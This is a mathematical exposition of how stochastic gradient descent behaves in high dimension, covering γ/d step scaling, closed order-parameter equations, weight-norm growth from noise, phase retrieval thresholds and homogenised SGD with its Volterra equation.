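# Deterministic high-dimensional limits of stochastic gradient descent and what they predict about weight norms

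## Learning curves, weight norms and the high-dimensional limit

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual method for fitting the parameters, or weights, of a machine-learning model. At each step, it takes a randomly chosen training example, or a small batch, computes how the loss on that data depends on each weight, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the examples are chosen at random, different runs generally follow different paths.

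In models with thousands of weights, the learning curve (training or test loss against training time) and the length of the weight vector are almost the same in every run of stochastic gradient descent. For some families of models, mathematicians have proved that simpler deterministic equations reproduce both with an error that vanishes as the number of weights grows. Because these equations predict the length of the weight vector, they offer a way to test the familiar argument that a model whose weights keep growing is fitting its data too closely and will do worse on new data.

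### A linear predictor and three losses

A linear predictor takes an input x of d numbers and outputs the weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩. For a numerical target y, the squared loss is ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)². In classification, y is +1 or −1 and the predicted class is the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, so the margin y⟨w, x⟩ is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)), falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩), is zero once the margin reaches 1.

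One SGD step with step size η has the same form for all three:

w ← w − η s x

Here s is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For squared loss, s is the prediction error ⟨w, x⟩ − y. For hinge loss, it is −y when the margin y⟨w, x⟩ is below 1 and zero otherwise. For logistic loss, it is −y/(1 + exp(y⟨w, x⟩)), whose magnitude shrinks smoothly as the margin grows. Every update is a multiple of the current input x.

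The risk is the expected loss on fresh data, which can be estimated using a held-out test set. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the training loss. A small gap does not mean that a predictor is good, since one that always outputs zero does about equally badly on training data and fresh data.

Streaming SGD uses each example once. In his lecture notes *High-dimensional limits of stochastic gradient descent*, Paquette (2023) writes a streaming update as a gradient step on the risk itself plus mean-zero noise. There is no fixed training set to memorise, and the loss on each new example before the update is an unbiased estimate of the risk, so the generalisation gap is zero by construction. Multi-pass SGD draws repeatedly from n stored examples, and its training loss can fall well below the risk.

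Paquette calls streaming an idealisation that almost always wastes data but is easier to analyse, because each new example is independent of the current weights. The theory of multi-pass training for nonlinear models is more recent. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) derives deterministic curves for training and generalisation error in models that depend on the input through a few weighted sums. It recovers streaming behaviour when the sample is large. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) studies a continuous-time approximation to multi-pass SGD with small batches.

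### What the weight norm measures

The weight norm ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Distance from initialisation is ‖w − w₀‖, where w₀ is the starting point. The two are equal when training starts from zero. Otherwise they can differ, because a weight vector can move far from its starting point by rotating while its norm stays constant.

If the coordinates of x are independent, with mean zero and variance one, then the output ⟨w, x⟩ of a linear predictor has variance exactly ‖w‖². The input scale must be fixed for the norm to have this meaning, because converting every input from metres to centimetres makes the inputs 100 times larger and the equivalent weights 100 times smaller without changing any prediction. In classification, doubling w doubles every margin but leaves every decision unchanged, so the norm of a linear classifier affects its logistic or hinge loss but not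 its error rate.

In a neural network, the weight norm is ambiguous even when the input scale is fixed. A hidden ReLU unit with output v·max(0, ⟨u, x⟩) computes the same function if u is multiplied by 10 and v is divided by 10. If u had length 1 and v was 1, this raises the squared norm of all the weights from 2 to about 100. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) uses this example to show that rescaling can make the distance between two parameter vectors arbitrarily large without changing either function. Distance from initialisation is therefore ambiguous in the same way. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats invariance to such rescaling as desirable but not required in a measure meant to predict generalisation, since networks have other ways to represent one function with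 different weights.

### Why the step is γ/d

Suppose again that x has d independent coordinates of variance one, so that its squared length is close to d. One step of size η on the squared loss multiplies the prediction error on the current example by 1 − η‖x‖², or roughly 1 − ηd. A step size of 1/d removes that error, 2/d flips its sign, and a larger step size increases its magnitude. It is therefore natural to write η = γ/d, where the scaled step size γ stays fixed as d grows.

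The same scaling comes out of the risk. Let the inputs be Gaussian and let y = ⟨β, x⟩ plus noise of variance σ², where the true weights β have length 1. The best possible risk is then σ²/2; write E for the excess above it, which equals ½‖w − β‖². A calculation in the lecture notes *Convex Quadratics IV* gives the average change in risk over one step:

−2ηE + η²[(d + 2)E + dσ²/2]

The first term is the progress made in a step, and the second is the damage from noise. The second has a factor of d because each step disturbs all d weights and the squared disturbances add up. With η = γ/d, both terms add up to order one over d steps.

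With d = 1,000 and no label noise, a constant step size of 0.1 multiplies the expected risk by about 10.8 at every step. A step size of one millionth lowers the risk by only 0.2% over a thousand steps, while a step size of 1/1,000 cuts it to about 37% of its starting value in the same time. More generally, Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues (2023) state in *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* that unless the step size scales as 1/d, SGD degenerates to pure noise or to gradient flow, the noiseless version of training with infinitely small steps.

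Classical convergence guarantees are of little practical use here. The schedule η = 1/k at step k satisfies the textbook conditions, but in Paquette's example with d = 2,000 it performs so badly that the plot's risk axis extends to 10⁴³. With η = 1/(kd), the risk barely changes over the same period.

For streaming SGD, training time t is the number of steps divided by d, but conventions differ between papers. *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* (Paquette, Paquette and colleagues, 2022) studies multi-pass least squares with inputs normalised to length about 1. Its step size is γ, with no division by d, and its unit of time is n steps.

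The scaling also determines how fast noise can lengthen the weight vector. Each update has squared length η²s²‖x‖², which is about γ²s²/d. As long as s stays of order one, d updates therefore contribute order γ² to the squared norm for any of the three losses.

### Why the curves agree when the weights do not

One unit of time is d steps, and each step changes the squared distance ‖w − β‖² by an amount of order 1/d. Part of that change is the predictable average above, and the rest is random, with a variance of order 1/d². The random parts have mean zero given everything that came before, so they are uncorrelated and their variances add. Over d steps, the total variance is of order 1/d, so the typical deviation from the predicted curve is of order 1/√d.

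*Convex Quadratics IV* makes this argument rigorous. For 0 < γ < 2 and any fixed interval of training time, the largest gap between the random risk curve and its deterministic limit tends to zero in probability as the dimension d grows. In simulations at d = 50, 200 and 800, the spread between runs shrinks at the predicted rate, by a factor of about four from d = 50 to d = 800.

A single weight also picks up noise of order 1/√d in that time. If a vector of length about 1 is spread over d coordinates, its weights are also about 1/√d in size, so the noise is about as large as the weight. The squared norm adds up d of these noisy squares, and the errors average out.

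Two long runs on separate data can end with nearly the same risk and weight norm but very different weights. When γ = 1, σ = 1 and ‖β‖ = 1, each run settles at β plus a random vector of squared length about 1. In high dimension, this random vector is nearly perpendicular both to β and to the other run's random vector. Both runs have a squared norm near 2 and a risk near 1. The squared distance between their weight vectors is also near 2, so they are about as far from each other as each is from the zero vector.

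For this reason the theorems describe summary statistics, which are single numbers computed from the weights, rather than the weights themselves. García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, study a model whose output is linear in the input but not in the weights. They bound the error for a broad class of statistics by a constant times d^(−ε), for any ε below ½. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, predicts the risk and the squared norm together for training on deliberately perturbed inputs. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) reports excellent agreement with simulation even at moderate dimensions.

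Some randomness remains even when d is large. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) analyses a small two-layer network on a classification task modelled on exclusive-or, which no linear classifier can solve. From random initial weights, SGD converges to a poor classifier with probability 29/32, however large the dimension. Widening the network raises the chance of success. The curve may be predictable given the starting values of the relevant statistics, but the random start can still determine which of several curves SGD follows.

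### The other limit: small steps at fixed dimension

The older theory of SGD holds d fixed and lets η go to zero while the number of steps grows like 1/η. Ben Arous and colleagues recount that the entire path of the weights then converges to gradient flow on the risk. *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) adds that there is a rich theory of the small fluctuations around that path.

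The step size η shrinks in both the fixed-dimension and high-dimensional limits, but the limits differ in the product ηd. In the regression example, noise adds roughly η²d to the squared distance at each step, or about ηd over 1/η steps. This total vanishes with η at fixed dimension but persists in the high-dimensional limit, where ηd equals γ.

For σ = 1, gradient flow ends at β, with squared norm 1 and risk ½, while SGD with γ = 1 ends with squared norm 2 and risk 1. Ben Arous and colleagues find a similar effect when SGD tries to recover a hidden direction from noisy matrices. The part of the weight vector perpendicular to that direction settles at a squared length equal to the scaled step size, whereas gradient flow would send it to zero. They call the step scaling at which such corrections persist "critical". Any step that shrinks faster with dimension gives gradient flow again. *Limit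 Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) works out the same division for single-layer networks.

The simpler theory still applies if the steps are tiny, but Ben Arous and colleagues point out that training then requires unlimited data and running time. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues instead use the large number of parameters to simplify the analysis, which lets them study steps large enough to make training unstable.

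### Three claims that can come apart

The first claim is that solving the reduced equations gives the learning curve of SGD. The second is that the equations predict how the weight norm changes. The third is that this change is informative about generalisation. The regression example shows that each claim can hold while the next fails.

With γ = 1, σ = 1 and ‖β‖ = 1 as before, and w starting at 0, the risk begins at 1 and stays there because the decrease from learning and the increase from noise cancel exactly. An equation for the risk alone predicts this correctly but does not determine the norm, because every w at distance 1 from β has the same risk. For example, w = 0 and w = 2β both have risk 1, but their squared norms are 0 and 4. Predicting the norm also requires the overlap ⟨w, β⟩, which rises as 1 − e⁻ᵗ. Together, the risk and overlap give a squared norm of 2(1 − e⁻ᵗ), which rises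 from 0 toward 2.

Changing the start or the label noise gives the other possibilities, all at γ = 1:

| Start | Label noise σ² | Squared norm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 1 | rises from 0 to 2 | stays at 1 |
| w = 0 | 0 | rises from 0 to 1 | falls from ½ to 0 |
| w = β | 1 | rises from 1 to 2 | rises from ½ to 1 |

The norm grows in every row, and the equations predict its growth exactly. In the second row it grows as the predictor learns the signal, and in the third as the predictor, which starts at the right answer, accumulates noise. The generalisation gap is zero throughout because the data are streaming. Anyone arguing for the third claim therefore has to specify the loss, the starting point, how the data are used, and whether the norm is supposed to track the risk or the gap.

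## Describing training by a few numbers, one of them the norm

In the regression example, the squared norm and the overlap with the true weights together determine the risk. If the average change in each of these two numbers over one step also depends only on the two numbers, then their current values determine all their later values, and the d individual weights are not needed. A set of statistics with this property is called closed. Whether a small closed set exists depends on the model, the data and the step size.

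### The squared norm in the physics of online learning

Physicists call such statistics order parameters, and in the 1990s they derived closed equations for them in neural networks. In *Learning by on-line gradient descent*, Biehl and Schwarze (1995) took the limit of many inputs and obtained deterministic differential equations that give the risk exactly. They first trained a single sigmoidal unit on labels produced by another unit of the same kind. The risk falls exponentially if the learning rate is small enough, but above a critical learning rate the trained unit cannot learn the other unit's rule perfectly.

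Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, studied a student network that sums the outputs of K hidden units and learns from labels supplied by a fixed teacher network with M hidden units. They tracked the squared norm Qᵢᵢ of each student unit's weight vector, the overlaps between different student units, and the overlaps between student and teacher units. For Gaussian inputs, the weighted sums into the units are jointly Gaussian, and their variances and covariances are the squared norms and overlaps of the weight vectors. The average of any function of those sums therefore depends only on these norms and overlaps. The risk and the expected change in each statistic over one step are both such averages, so the equations close.

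With a step size of γ/d, the squared norm of unit i obeys

dQᵢᵢ/dt = 2γ 𝔼[δᵢxᵢ] + γ² 𝔼[δᵢ²]

Here xᵢ is the weighted sum feeding unit i, δᵢ is the error signal in that unit's update, and 𝔼 is an average over inputs. The second term can only lengthen the weight vector.

Saad and Solla solved the equations for three student units and three teacher units at γ = 0.1. The student units first go through a long plateau, where each is equally aligned with all three teacher units. Without the γ² term, each student unit would have a squared norm of 0.2 on the plateau, and the risk would be 0.0203. The actual squared norm is larger, and the difference grows with the step size. Saad and Solla already called this difference the excess norm. It is the squared length of a part of the weight vector that lies outside the space spanned by the teacher's weights. To first order, the risk rises by about 0.81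 times the excess, so an excess of 0.01 raises the plateau risk by about 40%.

Later in the same run, each student unit specialises in one teacher unit, and its squared norm climbs to 1 while the risk falls to zero. The small excess norm on the plateau is harmful, but the much larger growth that follows comes from learning the task.

### Linear regression in two equations

For a single linear unit, the averages are elementary. Return to the regression example, with ‖β‖ = 1 and label noise ε of variance σ², and write m = ⟨w, β⟩ and Q = ‖w‖². The prediction error on a new example is e = ⟨w − β, x⟩ − ε, and one step changes the two statistics as follows:

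change in m = −(γ/d) e⟨β, x⟩

change in Q = −(2γ/d) e⟨w, x⟩ + (γ²/d²) e²‖x‖²

The average of e⟨β, x⟩ is m − 1, and the average of e⟨w, x⟩ is Q − m. The average of e² is Q − 2m + 1 + σ², which is the squared error ‖w − β‖² plus the label noise. Since ‖x‖² is close to d, adding up d steps gives

dm/dt = γ(1 − m)

dQ/dt = 2γ(m − Q) + γ²(Q − 2m + 1 + σ²)

Noise increases the norm through the γ² term. Part of each update is perpendicular to the current weights, and by Pythagoras' theorem that part adds to the squared length whatever the sign of the error, so these contributions never cancel. The overlap is linear in the weights, so it has no such term, and random updates in opposite directions average out.

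Gradient flow follows the same equation for m but lacks the γ² term. The squared error is Q − 2m + 1, so in this model the squared norm that noise adds equals the excess squared error over gradient flow throughout training.

If γ = 1, σ² = 0.25 and training starts at w = 0, the overlap is 1 − e⁻ᵗ, the squared norm is 1.25(1 − e⁻ᵗ), and the squared error is 0.25 + 0.75e⁻ᵗ.

| Time t | Squared norm | Squared norm under gradient flow | Excess norm | Squared error |
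|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The squared norm rises throughout, but the excess peaks near t = 1 and then shrinks. Updates add the most noise early in training, because prediction errors are largest then, and later steps remove some of it. The squared norm passes that of the true weights at about t = 1.6, when the squared error is 0.40 and still falling. Stopping then because the weights had grown too large would give a worse predictor than continuing to train.

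As t grows, m tends to 1 for any step size, and setting dQ/dt to zero gives the final excess norm:

Q − 1 = γσ²/(2 − γ)

With m = 1, the squared error is also Q − 1, so the final squared error equals the final excess norm. For σ² = 0.25, both are 0.08 at γ = 0.5, 0.25 at γ = 1, 0.75 at γ = 1.5 and 4.75 at γ = 1.9. They diverge as γ approaches 2, where the norm that noise adds, γ²Q, equals the norm that the gradient removes, 2γQ. Above γ = 2, the overlap still converges to 1, and faster than at smaller step sizes, but the squared norm grows exponentially. The weight vector then consists of the correct solution plus a perpendicular part that becomes much larger than it. Without label noise, the final excess is zero at every step size below 2.

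### A general condition for closure

Ben Arous and colleagues extended this reasoning to streaming SGD on a wide range of losses. Let u be any smooth statistic of the weights, and let V be the covariance matrix of the gradient noise. To second order, the average change in u over one step, divided by the step size η, is

−⟨∇risk, ∇u⟩ + (η/2) tr(V∇²u)

Gradient flow would produce only the first term. Their theorem requires this expression to approach a function of only the chosen statistics as d grows. The covariance of the random part of the change must also approach such a function, and the gradients and statistics must satisfy certain moment and smoothness bounds. These conditions need to hold only while the statistics stay bounded. Under these conditions, the path of the statistics converges to the solution of a differential equation, which is deterministic if the limiting covariance is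 zero and random otherwise. Time in the equation is the number of steps multiplied by η.

The second term corrects for noise. It vanishes for the overlap, whose second derivative is zero because it is linear in the weights. For the squared norm, ∇²u is twice the identity matrix, so the correction is η times the total variance of the gradient over all coordinates. In regression that total is of order d, so the critical scaling is η of order 1/d. If the step size shrinks more slowly than this, the limit may not exist.

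A closed set can contain more than two statistics. Ben Arous and colleagues need seven for a network with two hidden units that separates two Gaussian clusters. Of the seven equations, only those for the norms and overlaps of the weight components perpendicular to the line joining the cluster centres contain the noise correction. The exclusive-or network requires 22 statistics.

For some problems, no short list of numbers is enough to describe training. With correlated inputs, no finite set of polynomial statistics has a closed set of equations, even for linear regression, though homogenised SGD avoids this problem. A penalty on the absolute value of each weight also depends on more than the norm and the overlap. *Scaling Limit* (2017) instead tracks the joint distribution of the true and estimated coordinates, for regularised regression and principal component analysis. In high dimension,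 this distribution obeys a deterministic partial differential equation. The squared norm can still be computed as an average over the distribution.

The recovery of a hidden direction from noisy matrices is simple enough to solve with two statistics. Each sample is λvvᵀ plus Gaussian noise, where v is the hidden unit vector and λ is the signal strength. Let m be the overlap with v and r² the squared length of the rest of the weight vector. With a step size of c/d, the equations of Ben Arous and colleagues are

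dm/dt = 4m(λ − m² − r²)

dr²/dt = −8(m² + r²)(r² − c)

If λ is greater than c and the initial overlap is not zero, m² tends to λ − c once r² has settled at c, so the total squared norm ends at λ whatever the step size. At λ = 2, cutting c from 1 to 0.5 raises the signal's share of the squared norm from a half to three-quarters but leaves the total at 2, so monitoring only the norm would not distinguish the two final models. If λ is less than c, the overlap decays to zero and the squared norm ends at c, all of it noise.

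When tensors of order three or more replace the matrices, the noise correction also makes SGD lose the hidden direction if the initial overlap is too small, even with a strong enough signal. This barrier vanishes as c goes to zero.

### Single-index models, where the norm can run away

In regression, the norm diverges only at large step sizes. Rangriz applied the theorem to single-index models, in which the label is f(⟨β, x⟩) plus noise and the predictor is f(⟨w, x⟩), and found that for some choices of f the norm diverges at much smaller step sizes. The analysis covers functions whose average slope over Gaussian inputs is zero. For these functions, the overlap m stays at zero in the deterministic limit when training starts from random weights, and the squared radius r², the part of the squared norm perpendicular to β, follows its own equation. One term in the equation comes from the risk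 and can keep the radius bounded. The other comes from noise, is proportional to the step size, and always increases the radius.

In phase retrieval, f(z) = z², and the task is to find β, up to its sign, from the squares of its projections. Rangriz uses the squared loss without the factor ½, so a step size of c/d corresponds to γ = 2c. Without label noise, and with time measured as steps multiplied by step size, the radius obeys

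dr²/dt = 8r²[1 − 3r² + 2c(15r⁴ − 6r² + 3)]

Gradient flow, with c = 0, takes r² to 1/3. At c = 0.05, r² has a stable fixed point at 0.44 and an unstable one at 1.96, so it shrinks toward 0.44 if it starts at 1 but diverges if it starts at 2. As c increases, the two fixed points approach each other and merge at c ≈ 0.090. Above that value of c, r² diverges from every starting point.

The threshold for γ is about 0.18, compared with 2 in linear regression. The starting length also matters in phase retrieval, unlike in regression. In regression, the pull of the gradient and the push of the noise both grow in proportion to Q, so the step size alone determines which is stronger. In phase retrieval, the pull grows like r⁴ and the push like r⁶, so for any fixed step size the push is stronger once the weights are long enough. In the limiting equation, r² then reaches infinity in finite time, which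 corresponds to a number of steps proportional to d.

Below the threshold, the norm can settle before the model has learned anything, so a flat norm curve is not evidence that training has finished. At r² = 0.44 and m = 0, the weights have no overlap with β. Rangriz shows that, for label-noise variance up to 4, this state is unstable at every step size where it exists, so a tiny initial overlap grows and the run eventually leaves the state.

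### Data that are not Gaussian

The equations so far assume Gaussian inputs, but for linear regression this hardly matters as long as the coordinates are independent. If they have mean zero, variance one and fourth moment κ, the average of e²‖x‖² is (d − 1 + κ)‖w − β‖² + dσ². Gaussian coordinates have κ = 3, and any other fixed value changes the average by an amount negligible compared with d.

Independence between the input coordinates matters more. If a coin toss before each step decides whether to replace a Gaussian input with zero or multiply it by √2, the coordinates still have mean zero and variance one and are still uncorrelated. But half of the steps do nothing, and the other half use inputs of squared length 2d. With label noise, the squared norm then diverges at γ = 1 instead of γ = 2. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* appeals to the central limit theorem to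 extend its equations to arbitrary distributions with finite variance. This example shows that finite variance is too weak a condition unless the coordinates are also independent, or nearly so.

For nonlinear models, Gheissari and Jagannath's *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* considers losses that depend on the input only through a few weighted sums, and data made of one or more clusters with independent coordinates inside each cluster. If the cluster centres, the true weights and the initial weights are all spread out, with no coordinate much larger than 1/√d, the deterministic equations are the same as for Gaussian data with the same means and variances. This is because each weighted sum adds up many small independent contributions, so it is close to Gaussian. Most of the proof shows that SGD keeps the weights spread out for any number of steps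 proportional to d.

The result requires the inputs to have many finite moments, 24 for logistic regression, though Gheissari and Jagannath do not expect their moment conditions to be the best possible. The loss must also be three times differentiable. Smoothed ReLU units qualify, but ordinary ReLU units and the hinge loss, which have kinks, do not.

The spread-out start is essential. In phase retrieval with coordinates that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, if w has length 1 and all its weight is on one coordinate, then ⟨w, x⟩² equals 1 for every input, and the predictor is constant. A spread-out w of the same length gives an output that varies widely across inputs. The two starts can have the same norm and nearly the same overlap with β, yet their average updates differ, so the norm and overlap no longer form a closed set. Gheissari and Jagannath prove that starts aligned with a coordinate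 break universality in phase retrieval.

Their general theorem also allows the norm to blow up within a number of steps proportional to d, as happens in phase retrieval above the critical step size. A loss that grows slowly enough, combined with a penalty on the squared norm, prevents this.

### Finite dimension and long runs

At finite d, individual runs scatter around the predicted curve, and their average is also slightly off it. For regression with Gaussian inputs, the one-step formula gives the exact average of the final squared error:

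γσ²/(2 − γ(1 + 2/d))

At d = 50, γ = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the exact average is 0.26, compared with 0.25 in the limit. The limit is much less accurate near the stability threshold. At γ = 1.9, the limiting equation gives 4.75, while the exact average is about 20 for d = 50 and 4.99 for d = 800. For d = 50, the average diverges at γ ≈ 1.92. A few dozen dimensions can therefore be enough for the limit to be accurate at moderate step sizes, but large step sizes can require far more.

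*Convex Quadratics IV* bounds the gap between the quadratic statistics of streaming SGD, including the squared norm, and those of its continuous-time approximation. After k steps, the bound is roughly 1/√d times a factor that grows exponentially in k/d, and it holds for up to a constant times d log d steps. In the isotropic example with γ below 2, the exponential factor overstates how the gap grows. Under the equation for the squared error, any deviation decays at rate γ(2 − γ), so random errors fade instead of building up.

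Near an unstable point, the exponential growth is real. In the hidden-direction problem, a random start has an overlap of about 1/√d, which is zero in the limit, and the deterministic equations then keep it at zero forever. To see what happens, Ben Arous and colleagues magnify the overlap by √d. For c = 1, once r² has settled at 1, the magnified overlap m̃ obeys a stochastic equation driven by Brownian motion B:

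dm̃ = 4(λ − 1)m̃ dt + 2√2 dB

If λ is below 1, the overlap keeps returning to zero. If λ is above 1, it grows exponentially but takes time proportional to log d to become visible at the original scale. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore expect SGD to find the hidden direction in about d log d steps, longer than any fixed time horizon of the deterministic equations. The plateau that Saad and Solla found is also unstable. Its length depends on how far the starting overlaps are from perfect symmetry, and with exact symmetry the solution would never leave it. In their calculations, the starting overlaps were at most 10⁻¹².

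Universality can also fail during such an escape. Gheissari and Jagannath construct a single-index model in which Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs give the same deterministic equations, but give different magnified equations near the unstable point if the input coordinates have a non-zero third moment. The central limit theorem leaves an error of about 1/√d in the average update. This error is negligible while the statistics change by amounts of order one, but it is as large as the fluctuations that start the escape.

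## Homogenised SGD: a random equation that reproduces the learning curve

The closed equations for regression assume that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. When the coordinates are correlated, SGD learns some directions much faster than others, and the current risk no longer determines how quickly it will fall.

Let K be the covariance matrix of the inputs, and suppose that half of its eigenvalues are 1.9 and half are 0.1. If the error w − β has component c along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, that direction contributes ½λc² to the excess risk, and gradient flow shrinks this contribution at rate 2λ. Two predictors can both have excess risk ½ when the first has all its error in a direction with λ = 1.9 and the second has all its error in a direction with λ = 0.1. The first is then at squared distance 0.53 from β and the second at 10, and the first's excess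 risk decays 19 times as fast.

Adding a fixed number of statistics does not solve the problem as the dimension grows. Paquette shows that the rate of change of the risk depends on (w − β)ᵀK²(w − β), whose own rate of change depends on the same expression with K³ in place of K², and so on. If K has only two distinct eigenvalues, two statistics are enough, because K³ is then a combination of K² and K. With d distinct eigenvalues, it takes d statistics.

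Homogenised SGD keeps all d weights and simplifies the noise instead. The noise depends on the weights only through the current loss, so the equation can be solved for any set of eigenvalues.

### The equation for least squares

Paquette and colleagues study multi-pass SGD on n stored examples. The inputs are the rows xᵢ of an n × d matrix A, and the labels form a vector y. The training loss is a sum over examples, L(w) = ½‖Aw − y‖², and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is H = AᵀA. Adding a ridge penalty, which discourages long weight vectors, gives the full objective f(w) = L(w) + (δ/2)‖w‖². Each step of SGD picks one example at random and moves the weights by −γ times the gradient of that example's share of f.

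Homogenised SGD replaces these jumps with a continuous path W that starts from the same weights:

dW = −γ(t)∇f(W) dt + γ(t) √((2/n) L(W) H) dB

The first term, the drift, is gradient flow at speed γ(t). In the second term, B is a d-dimensional Brownian motion, a continuous path built from independent Gaussian increments, and the square root is a matrix square root. Over a short time dt, the noise has covariance γ²(2/n)L(W)H dt. The noise is strongest in the directions where the loss is most curved, and it shrinks as the training loss approaches zero. In one unit of time, or n steps, SGD uses only about 63% of the examples, because it samples with replacement.

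For streaming SGD with step size γ/d, the equation has the same form, except that the risk replaces the training loss, K replaces H, and d replaces n in the noise term.

### From the exact noise to the simplified noise

An older continuous description, the stochastic modified equation, has the same drift but copies the covariance of the SGD updates exactly. Let rᵢ = ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ − yᵢ be the prediction error on example i. Without the ridge penalty, one unit of time adds noise with covariance γ² times

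Σᵢ rᵢ² xᵢxᵢᵀ − (1/n) ∇L ∇Lᵀ

This matrix depends on every individual error, so the equation is hard to solve. Homogenised SGD drops the second term and treats the size of an error as unrelated to the direction of its input:

Σᵢ rᵢ² xᵢxᵢᵀ ≈ (1/n)(Σᵢ rᵢ²)(Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ) = (2/n) L(w) H

The two matrices need not be close entry by entry. What matters is their effect on the statistics of interest. For a quadratic statistic with Hessian T, the exact noise raises the average at rate

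½γ² Σᵢ rᵢ² (xᵢᵀTxᵢ)

If xᵢᵀTxᵢ is nearly the same for every example, it can be factored out of the sum as its average, tr(TH)/n. The result is γ²L(w) tr(TH)/n, which is exactly the contribution of the simplified noise. Paquette and colleagues call this averaging the "key lemma" of their proof. The dropped term changes the statistic at a rate of only about 1/n because it acts in a single direction, while the retained noise acts in many.

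The averaging is plausible in high dimension because xᵢᵀTxᵢ is then a sum of many small contributions. For the squared norm, T is twice the identity, so it is enough for all inputs to have the same length. For the training loss, equal length is not enough. Suppose half the inputs are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and the other half are unit vectors in identical pairs, each pair perpendicular to everything else. Then xᵢᵀHxᵢ is 1 for a single input and 2 for a paired one. If all the remaining error is on the paired inputs, the true noise raises the loss a third faster than homogenised SGD predicts, because homogenised SGD uses the average, 1.5.

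The stochastic modified equation does not have this flaw, but its guarantees are weak in high dimension. According to Paquette and colleagues, the proven comparison with SGD covers a time of order 1/n in their time scaling, which is a bounded number of steps, and the error does not shrink as n grows. Homogenised SGD matches SGD's covariance less closely, but the theorem comparing it with SGD is much stronger.

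### The Volterra equation

Homogenised SGD is still random and d-dimensional. To get a deterministic curve from it, we take γ constant and let λⱼ be the eigenvalues of H. The drift is linear in the weights and the noise has mean zero, so the average of W follows gradient flow exactly, and the noise only spreads W around that average.

Let vⱼ be the variance of W along eigenvector j, and let Ψ(t) be the deterministic value of the training loss. The drift shrinks the variance while the noise replenishes it:

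dvⱼ/dt = −2γ(λⱼ + δ)vⱼ + (2γ²/n) λⱼ Ψ(t)

Starting from vⱼ = 0, the solution is a weighted integral of past losses:

vⱼ(t) = (2γ²/n) λⱼ ∫₀ᵗ exp(−2γ(λⱼ + δ)(t − s)) Ψ(s) ds

The spread raises the training loss by ½Σⱼλⱼvⱼ above its gradient-flow value. Adding the two parts gives an equation for Ψ alone:

Ψ(t) = L_GF(t) + ∫₀ᵗ k(t − s) Ψ(s) ds

k(u) = (γ²/n) Σⱼ λⱼ² exp(−2γ(λⱼ + δ)u)

L_GF(t) is the training loss of gradient flow at time γt. The loss satisfies a Volterra equation, meaning that its current value equals a known term plus an integral of past losses weighted by the kernel k. Noise from larger eigenvalues is stronger but fades faster.

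Once Ψ is known, any other quadratic statistic R follows without solving another equation. If Tⱼ is the second derivative of R along eigenvector j, its deterministic value is

Ω(t) = R_GF(t) + (γ²/n) ∫₀ᵗ Σⱼ λⱼTⱼ exp(−2γ(λⱼ + δ)(t − s)) Ψ(s) ds

R can be the risk, the risk under a different input distribution, or the squared norm, for which Tⱼ = 2. In each case the noise comes from the training loss, since SGD's updates depend only on the stored examples. If the step size varies over time, γ(s)² goes inside the integral and γ(t − s) becomes the step size accumulated between s and t.

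The Volterra equation can be solved by hand for the eigenvalues used earlier. Suppose that n = d, that half the eigenvalues of H are 1.9 and half are 0.1, and that some weight vector fits every label exactly. With γ = 1, δ = 0 and an initial training loss of 1, split equally between the two groups of eigenvectors, the solution is exactly e^(−0.19t).

| Time t | Training loss, gradient flow | Training loss, SGD |
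|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Gradient flow removes nearly all the loss in the fast directions by t = 1. SGD never does, because errors in the slow directions keep producing noisy updates, and most of that noise goes into the fast directions. Under SGD, the fast directions therefore hold half of the loss throughout the run. Directions that would be independent under gradient flow interact in homogenised SGD, but only through the total loss.

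### When training is stable

A Volterra equation can be solved by substituting it into itself repeatedly. This gives the gradient-flow loss, plus the loss caused by the noise which that loss generates, plus the loss caused by the noise from the second contribution, and so on. The total weight of the kernel determines whether the contributions die out. For constant γ and no ridge penalty, each eigenvalue contributes (γ²/n)λⱼ²/(2γλⱼ), so

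∫₀^∞ k(u) du = γ tr(H)/(2n)

Training is stable if **γ tr(H)/(2n) < 1**. Above 1, each round of noise creates more loss than the round before, and the training loss grows exponentially. Below 1, the loss converges to

Ψ(∞) = L_GF(∞) / (1 − γ tr(H)/(2n))

When the inputs have length 1, tr(H) equals n and the condition is γ < 2, the same threshold as in regression with uncorrelated inputs. A ridge penalty relaxes the condition, because λⱼ²/(λⱼ + δ) replaces λⱼ in the trace.

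The threshold depends on the sum of the eigenvalues, not on the largest one. Each SGD step changes the average weights by γ/n times the gradient, so in this setting the average path stays stable at any fixed γ once n is large. As with uncorrelated inputs, only the fluctuations can diverge. Standard optimisation bounds based on the largest eigenvalue can therefore give a much smaller step size than SGD needs.

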